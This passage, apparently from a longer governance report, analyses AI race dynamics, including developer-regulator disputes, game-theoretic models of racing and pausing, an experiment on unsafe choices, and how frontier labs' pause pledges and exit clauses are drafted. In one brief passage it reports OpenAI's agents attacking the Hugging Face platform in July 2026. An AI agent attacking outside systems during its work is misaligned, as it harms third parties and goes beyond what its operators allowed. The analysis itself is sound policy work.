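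A simpler explanation is that the changes were easy to make. OpenAI might have made them even if only Italy had been at stake. The case is good evidence that a suspension can bring modest concessions quickly, but not that it would bring harder ones.

### A market too large to leave

Suppose complying with a safety rule costs a developer 10 a year. The developer would be better off leaving a country where it earns a profit of 4 a year than complying there, but it would be better off complying in the EU if it earns 25 there. Its threat to leave the EU is credible only if compliance costs more than 25, or if the developer expects the Commission to misjudge the figures.

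In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it could not. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. The theory would attribute this reversal to the value of the EU market. It is also possible that Altman never intended to leave and was warning legislators while the draft could still be changed.

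Developers have been more willing to withhold individual products than to leave a market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Meta gave up whatever the model would have earned in Europe, but its social networks stayed, so it kept most of its European income. It could also release the model later. Withholding a product is therefore a much cheaper way to put pressure on a regulator than leaving the market.

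In July 2025, Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Refusing had fairly minor consequences, because a company that didn't sign could still operate legally and sell in the EU. Meta's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a developer would give up European sales to avoid a safety rule.

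The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. Its AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers measures to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. The dialogue gives the developer time to improve its offer before it loses sales.

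The Commission's threat is also stronger when European users can switch to other developers' models. A restriction then does less harm to Europe, and a developer that withdraws loses customers to rivals that comply. Rival suppliers could therefore help a European regulator insist on safety limits, even though they helped the US defence department refuse them. The Commission would lose this advantage if no rival could match the developer's model.

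Altman's warning and Meta's refusals came before this power took effect, so they do not show how developers would respond to it. The EU case in the table covers only those earlier disputes.

| Question | Anthropic and the US defence department, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Developers and EU rules, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the government want? | Permission for all lawful uses | No foreign access, then stronger safeguards | Privacy changes and age checks | Compliance with the AI Act and, voluntarily, its code |
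| What could the developer do instead? | Give up the contract | Sell older models; no way round the order abroad | Stay out of Italy, but face the same law across the EU | Leave the EU or withhold products |
| What could the government do instead? | Use rival suppliers | Keep the controls in place | Keep the order in place | Enforce the law without the developer's signature |
| Who lost what meanwhile? | Anthropic lost government business; the department kept Claude during the phase-out | Anthropic lost sales; users lost the model | OpenAI lost Italian users; they lost ChatGPT | Meta lost sales of withheld products; Europeans went without them |
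| Who moved? | Anthropic on most limits; neither side on the last two | Anthropic added safeguards and made promises; the government lifted the controls | OpenAI made changes; the authority let it return | Altman withdrew his warning; Meta did not sign |
| Does the theory fit? | It predicts the parting, but not the wider punishment | Yes, though the demand also suited Anthropic | Yes, though the changes were cheap | Yes for the withdrawn threat; refusing the code was a weak test |

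## Predicting whether rivals will slow down too

Rivals mattered in the disputes between developers and governments because the government could buy from them instead, but they also affect whether a developer keeps its own promises. In the worked example with a penalty of 7 for releasing a failed system, the developer paused only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to pause. That likelihood depends on what the rival would gain by racing and whether slowing down would make the rival safer.

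Economic models differ on whether greater danger makes rivals slow down. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about whether one firm can see another's restraint and respond to it.

The earliest formal model of an AI race is Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team decides only once how many precautions to take, so no team can reward or punish another's conduct. Precautions slow a team down. The team that comes out ahead builds the AI, and its own precautions determine the chance of disaster. Teams therefore skimp on precautions to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that knowing more about rivals' progress can make this worse.

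### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety work can support, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The hazard of a disaster is zero as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and may grow with the firm's distance from it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

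A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at a rate of

e^(αA − βB)

Each firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance at the same pace.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year but they face a hazard, λ. If both pace, which means advancing at speed g alongside the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β) and they face no hazard. With a discount rate of r, the two paths are worth the following multiples of a firm's present annual profit:

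pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10 a year, profits grow by 10 percent a year under racing and 5 percent under pacing. Both firms then do better by pacing if the hazard of racing is at least 5 percent a year.

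In practice, the hazard would probably rise as the firms moved further past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by calculating an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising one. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of racing. If firms discount the future at 15 percent a year, the effective hazard is 6.4 percent and they prefer pacing. If they discount it at 30 percent, they give less weight to the later, more dangerous years, so the effective hazard falls to 3.7 percent and they prefer racing.

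Faster safety work reduces the growth lost to pacing. If g were 0.8 and the hazard were constant, pacing would lower growth by only 2 percentage points, so a hazard of 2 percent would be enough.

Faster profit growth raises the hazard needed to justify pacing. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 50 percent a year, the required hazard would be 25 percent a year. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, the lower of the figures used earlier to assess a pause, is an average hazard of about 7 percent a year. That would justify pacing at 10 percent growth but would be far too low at 50 percent. Anthropic's revenue has lately grown much faster than 50 percent a year, although revenue is not profit and better models were probably not the only cause.

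These firms care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would accept pacing at a lower hazard.

### When racing and pacing can each last

Even if both firms would be better off pacing, each might still race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing its plan alone. They compare a racing plan, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with a pacing plan. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance as the threshold does.

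The racing plan is an equilibrium unless a leader would rather slow down even against a rival that never will. A leader that slows to speed g against such a rival avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α of growth. It loses the full effect of the progress it forgoes because the rival keeps advancing either way. Racing is therefore an equilibrium only if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α, and pacing is one only if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

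If α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 percent a year. The values below are multiples of current annual profit for level firms at the threshold, assuming a constant hazard and a 15 percent discount rate.

| Effective hazard a year | Which plan is an equilibrium | Example hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | 2% | 14.3 | 10 |
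| 5% to 15% | Either | 10% | 6.7 | 10 |
| Above 15% | Pacing only | 20% | 4 | 10 |

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent and the leader is at the threshold, six months of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up in a year. If the rival then slows down too, the leader's decision to slow down is worth 9.1 times its present annual profit. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and slowing down is worth 6.4 times that profit. Racing from the start is worth 6.7 times that profit. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to join it.

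That is far below the two thirds in the earlier example, because this leader risks only its six-month lead and can start racing again. But the calculation assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

If a leading developer pauses training and a rival six months behind carries on, the rival is not necessarily refusing to cooperate, since the pacing plan requires it to catch up. The leader has therefore learned little about what the rival will do once they are level.

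Pacing also becomes harder to start if the firms are already far above the threshold, because their existing systems would remain dangerous while they waited for safety work to catch up. At a constant hazard of 10 percent, two equally advanced firms would both pause if safety work could catch up within about 3.2 years, and both would race if it would take longer.

Firms can also support pacing by threatening to race forever if either one departs from the plan. This threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. However, the threat cannot sustain permanent pacing if either firm would earn more when both race, so a single firm that stands to gain unusually large benefits from progress can prevent it.

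Firms that cooperate could still expose everyone else to a catastrophe. With the numbers in the table's middle row, Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that both firms could earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

### Why laboratories race in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing: laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and each counts the danger its speed creates for itself but not for its rivals. The scenario is the one used earlier to estimate the cost of a pause, now with three laboratories. Each chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research and keeps that share throughout.

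One laboratory wins a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds of beating any one rival by about 8 percent. With three laboratories, one that is a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

Suppose one of three laboratories considers arriving a month later. Let V be the hazard that the industry would avoid if all three delayed by a month. By delaying alone, the laboratory avoids a third of V. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected value to discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means V must be at least 8.25 percent.

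A common rule that delayed all three would leave their odds unchanged and avoid all of V. They would accept it if V were at least 0.25 percent. The two requirements differ by 8 percentage points, of which 7.5 come from the contest and 0.5 from the uncounted danger to rivals.

For N laboratories, the requirements are

racing: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

common rule: V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of final value and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds. The common rule here is the research share that maximises the laboratories' joint value. It does not count harm to the public.

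| Case | Compute for capability research | Time to the final model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each also counts the danger to its rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Being early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

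The 18 months is an assumption, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would give half their compute to research, as in the original scenario. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if laboratories race that fast despite a 75 percent risk, but it does not predict that they will race.

The 69-month result depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the best common rule allows 0.72 percent of compute for research, and Gan's formula then gives about 48 months. The length of the race matters less. The common rule would take 63 months if racing took 9 months, and 84 months if it took 36.

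Racing carries more risk than the common rule because the laboratories are in a contest and because they do not count the danger to their rivals. The share of this gap attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it when the laboratories already count the danger to their rivals closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. If the risk from racing is 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and the uncounted danger becomes the larger cause.

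In this model, laboratories would give more than half their compute to research at any risk below about 12 percent, even if being early won them nothing. Surveys of AI researchers report risks of 5 to 10 percent, so a policy that only reduced the commercial prize would not stop the race. The laboratories would also have to take into account the danger they pose to one another.

Gan finds that publishing all capability findings immediately would remove both causes. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would raise the danger for all of them, including itself, in the same proportion as it hastened their arrival. In reality, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

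### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan also fixes one laboratory's research share at a lower level and lets the other two choose their best response. The last column shows the risk under a common rule that imposes the same share on all three.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk when one is restrained | Risk when all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
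| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the common rule would. Most of this comes from the laboratory's own conduct, because it creates a third of the hazard. If it nearly stopped and its rivals did not respond, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent. The rivals' response accounts for the other 4 percentage points.

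The rivals slow down because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize. By Gan's formula, another month of head start would raise a rival's expected value by about 2.3 percent, down from 2.5 percent when three laboratories were competing.

Whether rivals slow down too depends on the size of the prize. Each laboratory also has some value of its own if there is no catastrophe. When one of three laboratories cuts its research slightly, the other two slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. Gan's prize is exactly three times that value, so a slight cut produces no response. A developer considering pausing alone can be more confident of removing its own share of the danger than of changing its rivals' behaviour.

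A rule on safety spending also has a limited effect if it doesn't restrict speed. Gan modeled raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. Racing laboratories put all their remaining compute into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent and leaving none for customers. The risk fell from 75 to about 54 percent. It would have been 4 percent if a common rule had also set the research share. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

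The laboratories probably speed up too much in this calculation, since it leaves out the revenue a real developer would lose by abandoning its customers. At a safety share of 10 percent, the laboratories still serve customers but raise research to 59 percent, and the risk is about 68 percent.

Laboratories respond similarly when safety research becomes more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and they kept their original research share, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain in safety.

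### More rivals, and a pledge they believe

A developer with several rivals has more of them to persuade, and each may have a stronger reason to race. In Gan's model, two laboratories would devote 11 percent of their compute to research, three would devote 50 percent, and four 95 percent, the most the model allows. The risk rises from 53 to 75 and then 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each additional laboratory adds its own hazard, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five laboratories.

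Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous.

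They also identify a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms expect to lose but still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In some markets with few firms, more resources would make AGI safer, because firms could do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting computing power in those markets could therefore make AGI more dangerous, even though it would slow development.

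The model gives some support for a pledge by one firm. According to the University of Chicago, if a firm convincingly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments, not that pledges always help.

The firms in this model choose only once, so a pledge can influence a rival only if the rival believes it before choosing. As in the worked example, the penalty for breaking the pledge must be large enough that pausing is the developer's best choice even if the rival races.

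Even then, the rival might not slow down, and in Gan's model it may speed up if the prize is small. Before making an expensive pledge, a developer needs to estimate how its own absence would change what the rival gains from another month of head start.

### Why greater danger does not always stop a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the cost of a catastrophe has no effect on when competitors deploy AGI. For example, suppose being first is worth 100 if the system is safe, the chance that it is safe is one half, and a catastrophe would cost every competitor 500. Deploying first is worth 50 − 250, or −200. If a rival is going to deploy an equally risky system anyway, waiting is worth −250. The expected cost of a catastrophe is 250 either way, so the competitor deploys even though its expected payoff is negative.

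If a catastrophe cost 5,000 instead, deploying would be worth −2,450 and waiting −2,500. The difference would still be 50, because the competitor bears the cost of a catastrophe whether it deploys or waits. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors deploy at an expected loss. This region grows with the cost of a catastrophe, because deploying brings an expected loss under more conditions while the incentive to be first stays the same.

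This result depends on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival is already accelerating. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face a similar problem when they are level and one of them will race regardless. If the other slows down, the racing firm takes the lead and the hazard stays the same.

But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can reduce the hazard by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. The rival may then slow down too, because it will share in the profits if both survive. The greater the danger, the more each firm has to gain from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore disagree with Tan mostly about whether one firm's restraint changes what its rival does, and whether coming second is worth anything.

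Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which two players choose before the race begins. In their model, cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's players decide during the race. Sharing the prize would help in Tan's model because the player who comes second would lose less.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the paper on a self-interested moratorium, adds states of unequal strength. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses slows down but may still win, and if it does, it wins safely. Pausing can therefore reduce the danger even if the other state races, which it cannot do in Tan's model. A catastrophe can also be worse for a state than losing to its rival.

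Four outcomes are possible:

- If both states consider a catastrophe costly enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If both fear defeat more, each races. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it.

A joint pause is more likely if winning would bring a smaller advantage, or if there is moderate doubt about whether either side can build superintelligence at all. The preprint uses each state's own estimate of how much harm a catastrophe would do. So a leading state that is certain of the danger can still face a rival that is not, and its warnings will help only if the rival believes them.

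The follower that races in this model wants to win, while the one in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan would stop after catching up. Both would look the same to the leader at first, so the leader would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the rival had accepted a penalty for racing past the leader.

### How people behave in an experimental race

There is little evidence from real companies to settle these disagreements. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how well such measures work in the long term.

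*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a participant forward by 1 step, while an Unsafe choice moved them forward by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

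Unsafe choices also raised the participant's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the version of the race. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the experimenters had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

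The strongest other pattern in the experiment was that participants tended to copy their opponent's last move. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe as after an opponent chose Safe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it in later rounds.

People who were behind chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. But when a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a lead slightly increased the odds of another Unsafe choice.

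The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. The experiment also had no condition without competition, so it cannot show how much competition increased risk-taking. The finding that players responded to their opponent's last move is better supported, but it also came from a search for patterns after the planned tests had failed.

Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At higher risks, the best strategy was to respond to the opponent's moves after starting with Unsafe (at 60 percent) or Safe (at 90 percent). These results come from a setting in which success strongly affects which strategies spread, but the setting that best matched the participants' behaviour had much more randomness.

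Participants were more likely to play Safe after their opponent had, which is encouraging for a developer thinking of slowing down first. But they saw their opponent's choice after every round, which is rarely possible with a rival's training runs. The setback also affected only the person who had taken the risk, so participants could protect themselves by playing Safe whatever their opponent did. A developer that pauses is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival.

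## Writing the trigger, the exit clause and the terms for resuming

Even a developer that predicts its rivals correctly can write a promise that fails. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's list of what a credible pause must specify: "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI), twelve companies now have safety frameworks, and the best-known ones differ considerably on these points.

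In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety measures lagged behind (quoted in Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

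Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser, since the company's response to possibly inadequate safeguards may include pausing deployment or further development. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capability and while it develops one with "Critical" capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier pledge with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

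| Text | What obliges a pause | What stops | What can release the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safety measures lag behind capability | Scaling, deployment or both | An extreme emergency |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk above the company's own threshold | Development or deployment | No stated exception |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Nothing strictly; a pause is one possible response | Deployment or further development | Other developers' failure to adopt similar measures |
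| OpenAI, April 2025 | Missing safeguards at High or Critical capability | Release at High; development at Critical | A rival's release without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No strong safety argument while it has a clear lead, or weaker safety than rivals that all have strong measures | Development and deployment | In the first case, no longer believing that it has a significant lead |

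### Choosing the test and the tester

A strict trigger obliges the developer to pause whenever a test leaves doubt, and a loose one only when the evidence of danger is clear. Suppose one in five new systems is dangerous. A loose trigger stops 60 percent of the dangerous systems and 5 percent of the safe ones, while a strict trigger stops 95 percent of the dangerous systems and 30 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100 systems, the loose trigger causes 16 pauses and misses 8 dangerous systems, and the strict one causes 43 pauses and misses 1.

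If the developer loses 6 from each pause, as in the worked example when the rival also pauses, it loses an extra 162 under the strict trigger, which prevents seven dangerous releases. The strict trigger is worth having if a dangerous release does more than about 23 of harm. Most of that harm would fall on other people, so a developer that writes its own trigger will tend to make it too loose.

The developer also has to choose between tests named in advance and a general argument that the system is safe. Outsiders can easily check whether a system passed a named test, but the test may miss a danger that nobody foresaw. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold. Someone then has to judge that argument. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating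 AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A good trigger therefore specifies in advance what happens when nobody is sure whether it has been met. OpenAI adopted such a rule for individual activities in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. A similar rule for a whole model would need to allow days or weeks, but it could also put the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

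Some triggers are too vague to bind anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but outsiders cannot observe what a company believes. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a different gap, because the company had not yet written the safeguards for its fourth safety level, though it promised to do so before reaching the third. In 2025, it dropped its commitment to define each level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat levels.

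A common sign of a bad trigger is that the developer keeps redefining it as its systems approach it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified the threshold in April, and in version 3.4 (July 2026) it decided that steady overall progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Its reason was that AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, without accelerating the trend. That is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a company that wanted to avoid a pause could make the same change, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

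The choice of tester matters for the same reason. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. The reviewer publishes comments but cannot stop anything. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has had to approve the reviewer.

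A developer's own staff know the system best and can test it early, but they work for a company that gains 10 from release. If staff run the tests and an outsider decides on the result, the process keeps much of the staff's knowledge and removes their conflict of interest from the decision.

### Naming what stops

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment, so the company could have kept it by delaying a release while it trained a stronger model. A promise that covers only release is easy to keep, since the developer can still use the withheld model for its own research. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI development, that research is the most important activity to restrict.

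A promise to stop everything can be too broad, because it can also halt the safety work that the pause is meant to make time for. When OpenAI halted work after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI then gave safety research priority in moving to secured systems, so the halt had probably interrupted some of that research. A better term lists which safety work may continue and under what conditions.

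If the scope of a pause is vague, reports of it can conflict. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a pause in release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported both, and said that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months. A customer waiting for a model and a researcher worried about its training could each misunderstand what had stopped.

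### Setting the terms for resuming

A developer can promise to resume on a set date, when it meets a standard, or when it feels satisfied. A date is easy to check and limits the cost, which appeals to investors, but the pause may end with the danger unchanged. A standard ties the pause to its purpose, but nobody can say in advance how long the pause will last.

Anthropic set an end date for its delay, but Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI relied more on standards in August. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their workloads until they met the new requirements, "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules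 after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI approved workloads one at a time, which limits the damage from a mistaken approval and lets safe work restart early. But both companies decided for themselves whether they had done enough.

Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period can make systems worse. In Qi's unreviewed model, two firms compete to release first. Once a firm announces that its system is ready, development stops and the firm must wait before releasing it. Suppose both firms would otherwise release after twelve months. Qi concludes that if the wait is three months, they announce after nine, so the public gets a less developed system at the same time as before.

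This does not seem to follow from the model's own payoffs. A wait that applies to both firms postpones all profits by three months and reduces them in the same proportion, so neither firm gains a new reason to announce early. They should announce after twelve months and release after fifteen. Even so, a waiting period helps only if somebody uses it to test or repair the frozen system, or to prepare for its release. The same applies to the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new model to research future ones.

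Qi also finds that a minimum standard can produce the best release time if the regulator sets it correctly. Setting it too high also does harm, because a developer that must prove its system completely safe may never be able to resume and will then look for a way out of the promise. The terms for resuming should therefore name the evidence that would be enough and fix that standard before the pause begins. If the standard is lowered during the pause, the most likely explanation is that the developer could not meet it.

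### What releases the developer from its promise

Anthropic justified version 3.0 by saying that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, went further, saying unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing, according to Qi. His claim is too strong if a developer's own systems are dangerous. In Gan's model of three laboratories, restraint by one laboratory achieved more than a quarter of what a common rule would.

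Critics have disputed whether Anthropic could make this change without breaking its word. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side argued that an earlier piece on such commitments had discussed escape clauses and presented the commitments mainly as a route to government policy. A commenter conceded this but replied that the same piece included a promise to "delay AI deployment and/or development" if needed. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this promise as allowing an exception whenever others did not delay.

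The earlier policies also had exceptions, but narrower ones. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote added in 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Yet Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) on the first page as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers who relied on that description had good reason to feel misled. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had doubted from the start that the company would really pause until its safeguards were sufficient.

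Version 3.0 obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, it must delay until it matches them. If it is in the lead, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This second duty has an uneven standard of evidence, since it begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and ends as soon as the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A stricter clause would oblige the company to pause if it reasonably believed it had a lead, and release it only on clear evidence that it had lost that lead. As a useful check, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on rivals' conduct to justify going ahead.

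OpenAI's 2025 exit clause has a trigger that is easier to observe: a rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before lowering its own requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, publicly acknowledge that it was changing its requirements, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but this minimum falls if the rival's safeguards are weak. If they stop 20 percent of attacks, safeguards that stop 21 percent would be enough. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met all these conditions.

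Google DeepMind's exception is broader still, because the company may decide not to adopt its own measures if other developers do not adopt similar ones. The Seoul commitments make no exception for what rivals do, but each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so it can also get out of its commitment by changing them.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board can approve a change that takes effect the day the company publishes it. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its stricter security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. It argued that misuse by large numbers of users was more likely to lead to disaster than theft by an employee. That may well be right, but the timing gave outsiders little chance to object.

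Changes made under pressure can also be improvements. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, while also adopting tougher safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A good amendment term would let a developer tighten its promise immediately but require long notice before loosening it.

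### Both pledges in the worked example

In the worked example, releasing a failed system is worth 10, while pausing is worth 4 if the rival pauses and 1 if it races. Anthropic's 2023 pledge applied whether or not the rival paused, except in emergencies. With these payoffs, it would have held whatever the rival did only if breaking it reduced the company's payoff by more than 9, and the policy included no penalty.

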